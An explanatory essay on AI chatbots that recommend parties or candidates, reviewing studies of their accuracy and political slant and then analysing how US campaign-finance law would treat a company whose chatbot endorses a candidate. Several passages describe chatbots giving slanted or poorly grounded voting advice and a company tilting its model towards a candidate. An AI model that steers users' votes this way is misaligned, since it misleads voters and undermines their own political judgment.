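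The Dutch interior minister told parliament in written answers that the answers of such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026). The failure of keus.nl alone can't establish that. For the German election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and other researchers built Wahl.Chat, which relies on party manifestos and flags questions that a party has not addressed. That should prevent some invented positions. Schimpf considers it less biased than ordinary chatbots, though he is judging his own product and concedes that a determined user can still get biased answers from it.

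Manifestos and campaign websites are also weak sources because politicians write them to win votes. Free Systems found that when GPT-5.4 compared the candidates in a Florida congressional primary, it repeated what they said about themselves. If a candidate claimed to care about affordability, the model reported this without checking it against the candidate's voting record. A match can therefore accurately reflect a candidate's promises and still mislead the voter about what the candidate is likely to do.

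The wording of a question also affects the answer, as Mia Taylor's exchange with Claude showed. *The politics of AI*, an early Brookings study of ChatGPT, found that even the same political question sometimes got a different answer when it was repeated at another time.

#### A worked example

Even a chatbot with perfect information would have to decide how much each issue counts. Suppose a voter and three invented parties, Ash, Birch and Cedar, rate four proposals from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

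| | Rent cap | Higher income tax | Stricter immigration limits | New nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ash | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Birch | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cedar | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

On each issue, a party earns 4 points minus the gap between its rating and the voter's. Ash gives the rent cap the same rating as the voter and earns 4 points. Birch's rating is two steps away, so it earns 2. A party's total is the sum of its points on all the issues, each multiplied by the issue's weight.

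| How the issues count | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 11 | 12 | 11 | Birch |
| Rent cap counts double | 15 | 14 | 12 | Ash |
| Immigration counts double | 12 | 14 | 15 | Cedar |
| Income tax left out | 8 | 8 | 9 | Cedar |

The voter's opinions are the same in every row, yet each party wins at least once. If the voter mentions that rent takes up half their salary, a chatbot could reasonably double the weight of the rent cap and recommend Ash or, just as reasonably, treat the remark as background and recommend Birch.

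The last row shows what can happen to moderate views. The voter gave the income tax a 3, which could mean a considered middle position or no opinion at all. According to a guide from Utrecht University, Dutch voting aids count "neutral" as an opinion but leave skipped questions out of the calculation. A voter who tells a chatbot "I'm in two minds about income tax" hasn't made clear which one applies. If the chatbot drops the issue, Birch loses the points it earned for sharing the voter's middle position, and Cedar wins. A chatbot that habitually dropped lukewarm answers would steer people away from centrist parties, which is one possible explanation for the Dutch results.

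A voting advice application also makes such choices, but it applies the same published method to everyone. Van der Burgt complains that neither the public nor the authority can work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer. But Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, points out that people who don't understand some of the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, end up clicking at random, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms.

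### Tests of accuracy and political slant

Two other American studies from 2026 are easy to mistake for evidence about voting recommendations. In one, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

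The 90% figure may sound worse than it is, because it combines factual errors, bias and problems with sources. Assuming that every factual error counted as a failure, at least 54% of the election answers failed only on bias or sources. The 36% with factual errors are more worrying for voters, since a wrong polling date can make someone miss the vote. But an answer can get every fact right and still match a voter to the wrong party, as the worked example shows, and an error about a senator's age wouldn't affect the match.

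The Washington Post tested political slant by asking six models questions on topics such as taxes, healthcare and the death penalty. It then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
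| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya's place in the middle of the table is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises it as a model with conservative principles. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to their models in the table.

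The Decoder doubts that "left" and "right" are adequate labels, because the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with the scientific consensus. A model that answers according to the evidence would look left-wing on those topics. The result for Claude doesn't necessarily contradict the 95% for even-handedness that Anthropic reported for the preceding version, Opus 4.7. Anthropic tested whether the model helps both sides equally well on request, and a model can do that while still giving a one-sided answer to a direct question.

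Neither study shows whether a chatbot names a candidate when a voter asks for one. The slant test is also a poor predictor of which candidate a chatbot would name, because users who ask for a match supply their own opinions. In Japan, those opinions affected the recommendations far more than anything else the researchers varied.

The Danish researchers asked the models for recommendations and also had them take positions on the statements in Altinget's tests. Based on those positions, all of the models were at the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Neither party is among the three that the models recommended disproportionately often, and one of those three, Liberal Alliance, is well to the right on economic policy.

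## Would a chatbot's endorsement be an illegal corporate contribution in the United States?

Most chatbot recommendations of candidates are probably legal. The federal ban on corporate contributions is relevant because corporations run all the best-known chatbots, and a chatbot that recommends a candidate to thousands of voters gives that candidate free help of a kind that campaigns spend heavily on. But such help is a contribution only if the company gave it in order to influence the election, and a company that does want to influence an election may usually do so if it acts independently of the campaign.

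The federal ban applies to ordinary companies only in elections for president, the Senate and the House of Representatives. State and local law governs other races, including the Los Angeles mayoral primary in which Claude advised Mia Taylor to vote for Karen Bass.

### The ban and its limits

The ban on corporate contributions is in section 30118 of title 52 of the United States Code. Section 30101(8) defines a contribution as a gift of money or "anything of value" made "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office". The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, counts in-kind contributions as things of value, according to its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) of a complaint against Google.

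A reply that favours a candidate could well be a thing of value, since the company pays for the computing and the reply may win the candidate a vote. The company's purpose is harder to establish when no employee wrote the reply.

Until 2010, a corporation could not spend its own money to urge the public to vote for a federal candidate, even if it had never spoken to the campaign. The Supreme Court ended that ban in Citizens United v. FEC, a case about a non-profit corporation that wanted to show a film criticizing Hillary Clinton on cable television shortly before the 2008 primaries. Corporations may now make independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that expressly support or oppose a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign.

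In *Independent Expenditures and Electioneering Communications by Corporations and Labor Organizations* (Federal Register, 2014), the FEC rewrote its regulations to match the ruling. It read the ruling broadly, concluding that corporations may pay for any election activity they don't coordinate with a candidate or party, whether or not it includes express advocacy (words that can only reasonably be read as urging a vote for or against a particular candidate). But it kept the ban on corporate contributions, which covers spending coordinated with a campaign because the law treats that spending as an in-kind contribution.

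A company whose chatbot endorses a Senate candidate therefore breaks this law only if it both meant to influence the election and coordinated with the campaign.

### The rule on corporate endorsements

The closest federal rule to a chatbot's endorsement is the FEC's rule for companies and unions that publicly announce whom they support. *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), allows a corporation to endorse a candidate and announce this to the general public. The cost is neither a contribution nor an expenditure if the company meets two conditions. It must not coordinate the announcement with the candidate, the candidate's committee or their agents. It must also spend no more than a trivial amount on any press release or press conference, which it can ensure by notifying only the journalists it normally contacts about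 non-political news.

According to the FEC's guidance page *Endorsing candidates*, a company may still discuss issues with candidates while deciding whether to endorse anyone, as long as it does not then coordinate the announcement with them.

Suppose an AI company endorsed a Senate candidate and had its chatbot relay the endorsement to every user in the state who asked how to vote. Under the rule, the general public is everyone except the company's shareholders, its executive and administrative staff, and their families, so it includes nearly all of these users. The company would not need to issue a press release. Read literally, the exemption covers any number of these replies.

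But the exemption is for announcements. A company normally approves an announcement's wording and publishes it once, where anyone can read it, whereas chat replies are private, vary by user and may go on to answer a voter's objections. The condition on press releases also suggests that the FEC meant to exempt only cheap publicity. It would be odd if a company lost the exemption by sending one press release to too many journalists but kept it while its chatbot argued the candidate's case to a million voters. The exemption probably covers a chatbot that reports its company's endorsement when asked, but probably not one that makes a sustained effort to persuade.

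Before Citizens United, the conditions limited what a corporation could legally do. The FEC explained in the Federal Register that it kept them in 2014 only to define which spending doesn't count as a contribution or expenditure. A company that fails the press-release condition has therefore made an expenditure, which is legal if it is independent. The company must report its independent expenditures if they exceed $250 in a year. If each reply cost a fifth of a cent to produce (an invented figure), the company would reach $250 after 125,000 replies.

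The rule also fits poorly when the company never intended an endorsement. If a chatbot urges people to vote for a candidate because of a quirk in its training, the company has not endorsed anyone and has nothing to announce. The company would have to argue in its defence that it had no electoral purpose.

### Gmail's spam filter

A dispute over a politically lopsided spam filter is the best guide to how the FEC might treat a similarly lopsided chatbot. In March 2022, computer scientists at North Carolina State University released a study of how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo Mail had handled campaign emails during the 2020 election. They had opened 102 accounts, signed them up for messages from Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and tracked which messages went to spam between July and November.

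In the accounts the researchers left alone, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook, however, marked 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones as spam, and Yahoo also marked more Democratic emails.

The researchers then tested whether a user's behaviour changed Gmail's results. Reading the messages made no significant difference, but moving them did:

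| What the user did | Republican emails in spam | Democratic emails in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Moved everything in the inbox to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

When users moved campaign mail out of the spam folder, the gap between the parties shrank from about 59 percentage points to about 5. The Japanese study of invented voters showed that a chatbot's recommendations similarly depend on the user.

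In April 2022 the Republican National Committee and the party's Senate and House campaign committees complained to the FEC. They argued that Google had made illegal in-kind contributions to Biden and other Democrats by cutting Republican candidates off from a major source of donations.

In its response, Google (2022) described the filter as part of a commercial product that more than 1.5 billion people use. It pointed out that the same policies apply to all bulk senders, including its own subsidiary YouTube. Google also criticized the study for testing only 34 Gmail accounts and ignoring technical signals, such as whether a sender is authenticated.

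The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023, finding "no reason to believe" that Google had made a contribution. It reasoned that even if the study was right and the filter treated the parties differently, a service that benefits one candidate is not a contribution when the company provides it for a genuine commercial reason. Google had shown such a reason, because people choose Gmail partly for its protection against spam and fraud. The researchers had also written that they had no reason to think the email services were deliberately trying to influence voters.

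Google won without explaining in any detail why its filter had caught so many more Republican emails. This matters for AI companies because they often can't explain why a model's answers favor one party. Under the FEC's reasoning, a company would not have to explain this if it could show that it built the chatbot to attract and keep customers.

The Gmail decision followed several others about online platforms. The FEC had dismissed complaints against Twitter for labelling posts that alleged fraud in the 2020 election and for blocking links to information from material it believed was stolen. The FEC concluded that Twitter had acted for commercial reasons, even though its actions may have helped Biden. It reached the same conclusion when Facebook, Google and Twitter removed or demoted posts that broke their content policies, and when Twitter banned a user under its hate speech rules. Twitter's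 commercial reason for the ban was that such content damages its brand and puts off advertisers.

A chatbot writes the endorsement itself, whereas Gmail only sorted messages that other people had written. Words urging a vote look much more like an attempt to influence an election than a spam filter does. But the FEC has accepted that openly political material can have a commercial purpose. It found no violation by the distributors and marketers of *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's film attacking President George W. Bush, because they were carrying on a genuine business. A company that sells answers to questions could make the same argument about its answers about elections.

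None of these decisions concerned a recommendation written by a company's own software, so applying them to chatbots is an inference. They also depended on whether the evidence before the FEC justified opening an investigation, and the Republican committees had no documents showing that anyone at Google wanted to help Biden. The case would be very different if an executive had emailed engineers asking them to make a chatbot favour a candidate.

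### When does a message count as coordinated?

If a company does have an electoral purpose, the legality of its spending depends on its dealings with the campaign. Under the statute, spending is coordinated if the company acts in cooperation, consultation or concert with a candidate or party, or at their request or suggestion. For messages, the FEC uses a more detailed test, mentioned in its overview *Communications and other support by corporations and labor organizations*. A message is a "coordinated communication" only if it meets all three parts of the test.

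A message meets the payment part when someone other than the candidate pays for it. A chatbot's replies would easily meet it if the AI company covers their cost.

The conduct part concerns the company's dealings with the campaign. One way to meet it is a "substantial discussion" in which the company learns about the campaign's private plans, projects, activities or needs. An AI company would probably meet it if a campaign manager told the company that the candidate was losing support among suburban parents, and the company then had its chatbot stress the candidate's record on schools.

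A chatbot's endorsement may not meet the content part, which mostly covers "public communications". These are broadcasts, newspapers, magazines, outdoor advertising, mass mailings, telephone banks and other political advertising to the general public. Internet messages count only if someone has paid to place or promote them on another person's website. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) from the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter enforcement, quotes the definition in full.

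A chatbot's reply in its own company's app is an internet message that the company has not paid anyone else to carry. Under the rule's wording, it is not a public communication, so it cannot be a coordinated communication either, however closely the company worked with the campaign. The result would probably be the same if a newspaper put the chatbot on its own website, because the developer would not normally be paying the newspaper; the newspaper would be paying the developer. The result would change if the AI company paid a social network to promote screenshots of the endorsement. A voice model that phoned voters could also fall within the rule, since telephone banks are on the list.

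A catch-all rule treats coordinated spending that doesn't pay for a coordinated communication as an in-kind contribution to the candidate. The FEC has rejected the argument that this rule covers any coordinated message that doesn't meet the three-part test.

### The canvassing opinion and the suit against it

In January 2024 Texas Majority PAC, a political committee, asked the FEC whether the cost of a door-to-door canvass would be a contribution to the federal candidates it supported. The committee planned to pay canvassers to read from scripts and hand out leaflets that openly supported the candidates, and to consult the candidates about the work.

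The commissioners decided by four votes to two in March 2024 that it would not. They accepted that the canvassing costs were expenditures, but concluded that doorstep conversations are a traditional grassroots activity rather than the kind of mass communication that the content part covers. The catch-all did not apply either, they held, because it is for spending on things other than communications, and canvassing is a communication. An alternative draft would have treated paid canvassing as political advertising, much like a telephone bank, but it failed by two votes to four.

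An FEC advisory opinion protects the person who asked for it and anyone whose activity is the same in every important respect. A chatbot is too different from a canvasser for an AI company to rely on that protection, but the opinion's reasoning would still help the company. The company's argument on the content part would be stronger than the Texas committee's, because the definition of a public communication explicitly excludes most internet messages, whereas the commissioners had to interpret it to exclude canvassing.

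The Campaign Legal Center sued the FEC over the opinion on 6 May 2026, asking a federal court in Washington to set it aside. The center mainly argues that Congress classed all coordinated expenditures as contributions, with no exception for messages outside the FEC's definition. It says the opinion lets candidates hand over large parts of their campaigns to outside groups that face no contribution limits. The complaint also quotes Donald Trump's 2024 political director, James Blair, who reportedly called the opinion a "game-changer".

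The group is a party to the case and describes the law in its own favor, but it has a strong precedent. In another of its cases, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2024 that the FEC had read the internet exclusion too broadly. A political committee had coordinated all its spending with one presidential candidate, and the controlling commissioners had exempted any cost with even a remote connection to something that later appeared online. The court held that this exemption conflicted with the statute's broad definition of an expenditure.

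Under that ruling, the law may treat a chatbot's replies differently from the work behind them. Suppose that, at a campaign's request, a company commissions a poll of undecided voters, has three engineers spend two weeks adjusting the model, and then serves a million replies in its own app. The replies have the strongest claim to the internet exclusion. The poll's claim is weak because the company could use the poll for many other things. The engineers' work falls in between, since it produces only the replies but costs far more than posting a message online. If the Campaign Legal Center wins, even the replies might count as a contribution.

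### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

The Supreme Court's latest ruling on coordination does not directly help AI companies. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), decided 6–3 on 30 June, the Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. A national party committee could previously spend at most $130,600 in this way on a House candidate. The limit for a Senate candidate ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million, depending on the state.

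In a footnote to the majority opinion, Justice Kavanaugh left open the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups. He reasoned that parties have an especially strong interest in working with their candidates. An AI company has no such relationship with a candidate. The ban on corporate contributions stands, and the law firm Covington advised in a 2026 note on the decision that the limits on contributions by corporate political action committees were also unaffected.

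The Court's reasoning could still matter in a later case. The FEC's summary, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), explains that the majority recognised only one legitimate reason to restrict campaign money, which is to prevent corruption or its appearance, meaning the exchange of money for official acts. A company might argue that a few sentences in a chat window pose little danger of such an exchange. The argument would be weak for a company with billions of dollars at stake in AI regulation, because a candidate could be very grateful for a million favourable replies.

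The decision more immediately affects parties that want their own chatbots. A party can now pay an AI company the normal price for a chatbot that promotes a Senate candidate, design it together with the campaign, and spend any amount on it. The AI company would be an ordinary supplier and would make no contribution. Its usage policy could still prohibit the project, as OpenAI's ban on campaign messaging probably would.

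### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five things an AI company might do. "Settled" means a statute, regulation or court decision answers the question. "Inference" means the answer comes from applying decisions about other products or activities to chatbots.

| Case | Likely answer | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves the model with a lean towards a candidate that the company did not intend | Not a contribution | Inference, well supported by the Gmail decision |
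| The model recommends the candidate who best fits a user's stated views | Not a contribution | Inference, well supported by the Gmail decision and the rule on voter guides |
| The company instructs the model to favour a candidate, without involving the campaign | Legal independent spending | Settled that corporations may spend independently; inference that this covers chat replies |
| The company gives the same instruction after talks with the campaign | Legal if the talks only helped the company choose; possibly an illegal contribution if the campaign helped plan the replies | Settled that talks before an endorsement are allowed; the rest is open |
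| The company gives one campaign a free or discounted chatbot service | Illegal in-kind contribution | Settled for services in general; inference only in applying it to chatbots |

An unintended lean is the easiest case while the company doesn't know about it. Suppose an audit then shows that the model recommends the same Senate candidate to 70 of 100 voters whose views are evenly divided. The company's reasons are still commercial if it leaves the model alone because retraining is expensive or might make it worse at other tasks, but if it does so because its executives like the result, they have arguably adopted an electoral purpose. Proving that would take evidence of what the executives said or wrote, since the model would behave the same way in either case. Even then, the spending would be independent unless the campaign was involved.

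A matched recommendation is safer still, because the company does not decide which candidate benefits. The voter-guide rule in the eCFR also allows a company to publish comparisons of candidates without making a contribution or an expenditure, provided that it does not work with the candidates on the guide and the guide contains no express advocacy. A neutral comparison by a chatbot would fit this rule well. "Alvarez fits you better" might fit too, but "Vote for Alvarez" would not, because it is express advocacy. A matched reply that fell outside the rule would still not be a contribution, because the company would not have coordinated with anyone or chosen a candidate to support.

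When the company itself picks the candidate, its commercial defence becomes much weaker. xAI once edited Grok's instructions to protect Elon Musk's reputation, and adding a line in favour of a Senate candidate would be no harder technically. The company might argue that strong political opinions attract customers, pointing to Gab, which advertises Arya as a conservative model. That could explain a general political slant, but it is less convincing for an instruction that names one candidate and applies only until election day.

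But the company doesn't need the commercial defence here. Since Citizens United, corporations have been free to spend money independently to support a candidate, and the FEC's 2014 rule doesn't limit this to traditional advertising. The company would have to consider its duties to report the spending and to say who paid for the message, and it might check whether the press exemption applies. The law on contributions covers dealings between donors and candidates and wasn't designed to guarantee neutral advice, so a company can secretly tilt a chatbot towards a Senate candidate without making a contribution, though voters may find this alarming.

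The law is most uncertain when the company has talked with the campaign before the endorsement. If the company interviewed both candidates about AI policy and then chose one by itself, the FEC's guidance permits that. If the campaign asked the company to instruct the chatbot to endorse its candidate, supplied talking points or chose which voters to target, the endorsement looks like a contribution under the statute. The company would then have to rely on the FEC's exclusion for internet messages and on the reasoning of the canvassing opinion, which a court may reject. If the head of an AI company also advises a campaign, it would be hard to show that the company and the campaign made their decisions separately.

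A candidate who knowingly accepts a prohibited contribution also breaks the law, as does a company officer or director who consents to one. To find out whether its specific plan is legal, a company could ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, and the FEC would normally have 60 days to answer.

Giving a single campaign free or discounted service is the clearest violation, whatever the chatbot tells voters. Under the regulation quoted in Google's response, goods or services supplied below the usual and normal charge are in-kind contributions. Suppose a company normally charges $30 a month for each user. A campaign with 40 staff would pay $7,200 over six months. If the company charged it only $1,200 as a favour, it would be contributing $6,000. An individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–2026 cycle, but a corporation may give nothing. The regulations let companies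 sell food and drink to campaigns at a discount, up to $1,000 per candidate in each election, but this exception doesn't cover software.

A campaign worker who uses the free version of ChatGPT receives no contribution, because OpenAI offers that version to everyone on the same terms. Companies may also give political customers special treatment for business reasons. In 2018 the FEC allowed Microsoft to provide free account security to customers involved in elections, since a hacked campaign would have damaged Microsoft's reputation. On similar grounds, an AI company could probably offer all federal campaigns a free tool for detecting fake videos of their candidates. The FEC doesn't require suppliers to serve every political persuasion, so the company could also turn some campaigns away, as long as it chose its customers by objective business criteria.

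## Which other American election rules could apply to the company behind a chatbot?

A company that tells its chatbot to endorse a Senate candidate, without involving the campaign, does not make a campaign contribution. It may still have to publicly report what it spent.

### Reporting an endorsement

The duty covers independent expenditures, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* limits to express advocacy. Suppose a candidate named Brandt is running for the Senate in Ohio. "Vote for Brandt on Tuesday" is express advocacy. "If I had a vote, I would give it to Brandt" is harder to classify because it contains no request, although someone who has just asked how to vote will probably take it as advice. A chatbot that always describes Brandt first and more warmly does not expressly advocate voting for Brandt, so the company would have nothing to report, even if the bias were deliberate.

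The deadlines are in a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?*

| Spending on one election in a calendar year | When the company must report |
|---|---|
| More than $250 | At the end of the quarter |
| $10,000 or more, up to the 20th day before the election | By the end of the second day after the message goes out, and again for each further $10,000 |
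| $1,000 or more after that | By the end of the next day, and again for each further $1,000 |

The company must name the candidate, give the amount, date and purpose of each expenditure, and certify under penalty of perjury whether it coordinated with a campaign. The two faster deadlines run from the day a message is "publicly distributed or otherwise publicly disseminated". A television advertisement has such a day, but chat replies reach one person at a time, in private, over months, and it isn't obvious that any of them is publicly distributed.

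The rule also has no formula for calculating what a reply costs. In an invented example, the chatbot endorses Brandt in 2 million replies, each using a fifth of a cent of computing. Engineers' time on the endorsement cost $12,000. The model cost $5 billion to develop and will produce 500 billion replies in its lifetime, so each reply's share of the development cost is one cent.

| What the company counts | Cost per reply | Total | Two-day reports, if every reply went out at least 20 days before the election |
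|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $0.002 | $4,000 | None |
| Computing and the engineers' work | $0.008 | $16,000 | One |
| Computing, the engineers' work and a share of development | $0.018 | $36,000 | Three |

The company could argue for the first row because computing is the only cost that rises with each reply. A critic could argue for the last row by comparison with television, where the price of an advertising slot helps pay for the station's studios and transmitters. The middle row seems the most defensible, since it includes everything the company spent on the endorsement and nothing it would have spent anyway. But a company could choose any of the three in good faith, and the largest total is nine times the smallest.

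The company would also have to count the replies, which means searching private conversations for those that urged a vote. It would then have to work out which state each user votes in, because the thresholds apply to each election separately. If a chatbot endorsed candidates in ten Senate races, with 120,000 replies in each, and the company counted only computing costs, it would spend $240 per race and owe no report on the 1.2 million endorsements.

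### Disclaimers and paid recommendations

Anyone who pays for an advertisement urging a vote in a federal race normally has to identify themselves in it. This rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, mostly applies to "public communications", a category that excludes unpaid internet messages. The exclusion dates from the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006), which added paid online advertisements to the category after a court ruled that the FEC could not exempt the whole internet. The FEC later added paid messages on other people's devices and applications, partly to cover future technologies. The current definition is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public communication*.

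An AI company that endorses Brandt in its own app therefore needs no disclaimer. A user who reads "Vote for Brandt" would not learn from the reply that the company's executives had chosen him.

The rules differ when someone else has paid for the recommendation. Suppose a political committee called Renters United pays an AI company to add "Vote for Brandt" whenever an Ohio user asks about the Senate race. OpenAI's ban on political advertisements would rule this out in ChatGPT, but a company without such a ban could sell it. Because Renters United would have paid to place a message on another person's application, the message would need a disclaimer such as "Paid for by Renters United, 12 Elm Street, Dayton, Ohio. Not authorized by any candidate or candidate's committee."

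Users must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking on anything. Lettering at least as large as most of the other text is big enough. The committee could use a shorter version with a link only if space limits built into the medium would make the full text fill more than a quarter of the message. A chat window has almost no such limits. If a voice assistant gave the recommendation with no text or picture, the disclaimer would have to be in the audio.

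Whoever pays for a message is responsible for the disclaimer, even if they did not write the message. Renters United therefore could not avoid this duty by letting the model choose the wording.

The rule is less clear if the committee pays the AI company to have the model consult the committee's policy papers before other sources, instead of paying for specific words. The definition covers payments that increase a communication's "circulation, prominence, or availability" on a platform, as this payment would for the papers. But the recommendation that the model writes after reading them is a new text, and the committee could argue that it never paid to place that text.

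Disclaimer requirements also depend on who pays. Political committees need disclaimers on all their public communications, while other payers generally need them only on messages that urge a vote or ask for money. An ordinary company could therefore pay for favorable descriptions of Brandt without identifying itself, as long as the replies didn't urge a vote. A political committee that offers the public its own chatbot needs a disclaimer on it, because the rule covers all public websites and internet applications of political committees.

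### Is an AI company part of the press?

A newspaper that endorses a Senate candidate files no report, regardless of what the editorial cost. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions to Contributions*, the cost of carrying a news story, commentary or editorial is not a contribution. Under its *News story, commentary, or editorial by the media*, that cost is not an expenditure either. Both rules list websites and "any Internet or electronic publication" along with newspapers, magazines and broadcasters.

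The FEC first considers whether an organisation is a press entity. If it is, the FEC applies a two-part test, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. No political party, political committee or candidate may own or control the organisation, and it must be acting as a press entity in the activity in question. Ownership by a large political donor does not disqualify it.

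The FEC applied the test to websites in *AO 2005-16*, an advisory opinion for Fired Up, a group of political blogs. Fired Up passed because its sites were open to the public, providing news was one of their primary functions, and its staff wrote many of the stories and controlled the content every day. Neither bias nor openly urging readers to vote for someone affected the result.

The FEC has since applied the exemption more broadly. *Advisory Opinion 2010-08* (2010) extended it to the political films of Citizens United, the group behind the Supreme Court case, and to the marketing for those films. The FEC had denied the group the exemption in 2004, when it had made only two documentaries. The FEC has also treated a television contest among would-be presidential candidates as commentary.

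An AI company could reasonably argue from these decisions that it qualifies for the exemption. Its chatbot is open to the public on a website, about one in eight American adults gets news from chatbots, and an endorsement is commentary in the ordinary sense. Since the FEC does not require objectivity, a company would not lose the exemption merely for telling its model to favour Brandt.

The comparison with Fired Up is weakest on editorial control. Fired Up's staff decided each day what appeared on its sites, whereas nobody at an AI company reads a reply before the voter does. The company could answer that it controls replies through training and standing instructions, but that argument is stronger for an endorsement that executives ordered than for one that emerged from training by accident. A private reply written for one person also fits poorly under a rule about publications. And news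 is only a small part of what a general-purpose chatbot produces, alongside computer code, translations and homework help.

FEC commissioners have disagreed about how far the exemption should reach. When Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of warehouse stores, ran political material in its magazine, three commissioners thought the exemption should protect any story in a periodical, whatever the publisher's motive. A fourth objected that a retailer is not a press entity. Treating any company with a newsletter as the press would make the limits on corporate contributions easy to evade, but letting the FEC decide who counts would mean that a government agency chooses which publishers may speak freely.

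The exemption probably covers a newspaper's chatbot that repeats the paper's editorial endorsement, because the editors wrote it and the chatbot only delivers it. Under the Fired Up reasoning, the exemption probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, though commissioners who share the broad view of the Sam's Club case might well disagree.

### When the deployer is not an ordinary company

So far the deployer has been an ordinary American corporation. Other deployers have less freedom.

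| Deployer | Main restriction | Elections covered |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | No contributions or election spending, even if independent | Federal, state and local |
| National bank or federally chartered corporation | No contributions and, on the statute's wording, no independent spending | Federal, state and local |
| Tax-exempt charity | No statements for or against a candidate | Federal, state and local |
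| Federal agency | Employees may not use their official authority to affect the result | Federal, state and local |

The foreign ban, in the part of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Contribution and Expenditure Limitations and Prohibitions*, covers companies organised abroad or with their main place of business abroad, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. If Mistral instructed Le Chat to tell Americans to vote for Brandt, it would be no defence that Mistral had no contact with his campaign. An unintended lean would probably not break the ban, for the same reason that it isn't a contribution. A federal court upheld the ban in Bluman v. FEC in 2011 but interpreted it as allowing foreigners to discuss political issues, so Le Chat could still criticise a candidate's tax plan.

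Suppose an American company offers the public a model that a Chinese developer has trained to favour Brandt. The developer has arguably made an illegal expenditure. The American company violates the rule only if it knew, because the rule forbids knowingly giving substantial assistance to such spending.

American AI companies should also check which employees take part in decisions about election spending, because foreign nationals may not do so, even indirectly. The term covers people who are not American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. A French engineer on a work visa could safely improve the chatbot's answers in general, but should stay out of a decision to endorse Brandt.

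Section 30118 bars national banks and congressionally chartered corporations from making contributions or expenditures in elections to any political office. A national bank's customer-service chatbot that endorsed a candidate for mayor could therefore cause a legal problem that the same words from ChatGPT would not. Citizens United gives banks a strong argument that the ban on independent spending is unconstitutional, but the case concerned an ordinary corporation. The simplest course for a bank is to keep its chatbot from discussing which candidates to support.

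The most strictly worded rule applies to charities. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers most universities, churches and think tanks, bars an exempt organisation from intervening in any campaign for public office, including by publishing statements. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its tax exemption. Charities may publish neutral voter guides, so a neutral comparison by a charity's chatbot should be safe. A matched recommendation is riskier, because "Alvarez fits you better" is a statement in favour of a candidate even though the user supplied the criteria.

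The rule on charities is relevant to ChatGPT because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Tax law generally treats a charity and its commercial subsidiary as separate, so an endorsement by ChatGPT would not normally count against the foundation, but it might if the foundation's directors had ordered it.

Federal agencies are largely outside campaign-finance law because the statute's definition of a "person" excludes the federal government, according to PolicyRisk, an online guide to federal statutes. But the Hatch Act restricts political activity by federal employees, and an official who told an agency's chatbot to recommend Brandt would almost certainly violate it. State law limits local bodies. In Stanson v. Mott (1976), for example, California's supreme court held that public agencies may not spend public money on one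 side of an election campaign without clear legal authority. Under that ruling, a county would find it hard to defend a chatbot that endorsed a candidate.

### Rules written for AI

The only federal election rule that mentions AI by name covers fraudulent misrepresentation, not endorsements. In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC to ban the use of AI to misrepresent candidates or parties in campaign advertisements. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) records that on 19 September 2024 the commissioners declined to start work on new regulations. They instead adopted an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), which explains how an existing ban applies to AI.

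Under that ban, a candidate's campaign may not pose as another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pose as a candidate or party to raise money. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, the ban is "technology neutral", so it applies equally to AI-generated media and forged signatures. A campaign that cloned a rival's voice to announce the rival's withdrawal would break it. ChatGPT would not break it by endorsing Brandt, because it would not be posing as anyone. A chatbot that pretended to be Brandt's official assistant and asked for donations would be much more likely to break it.

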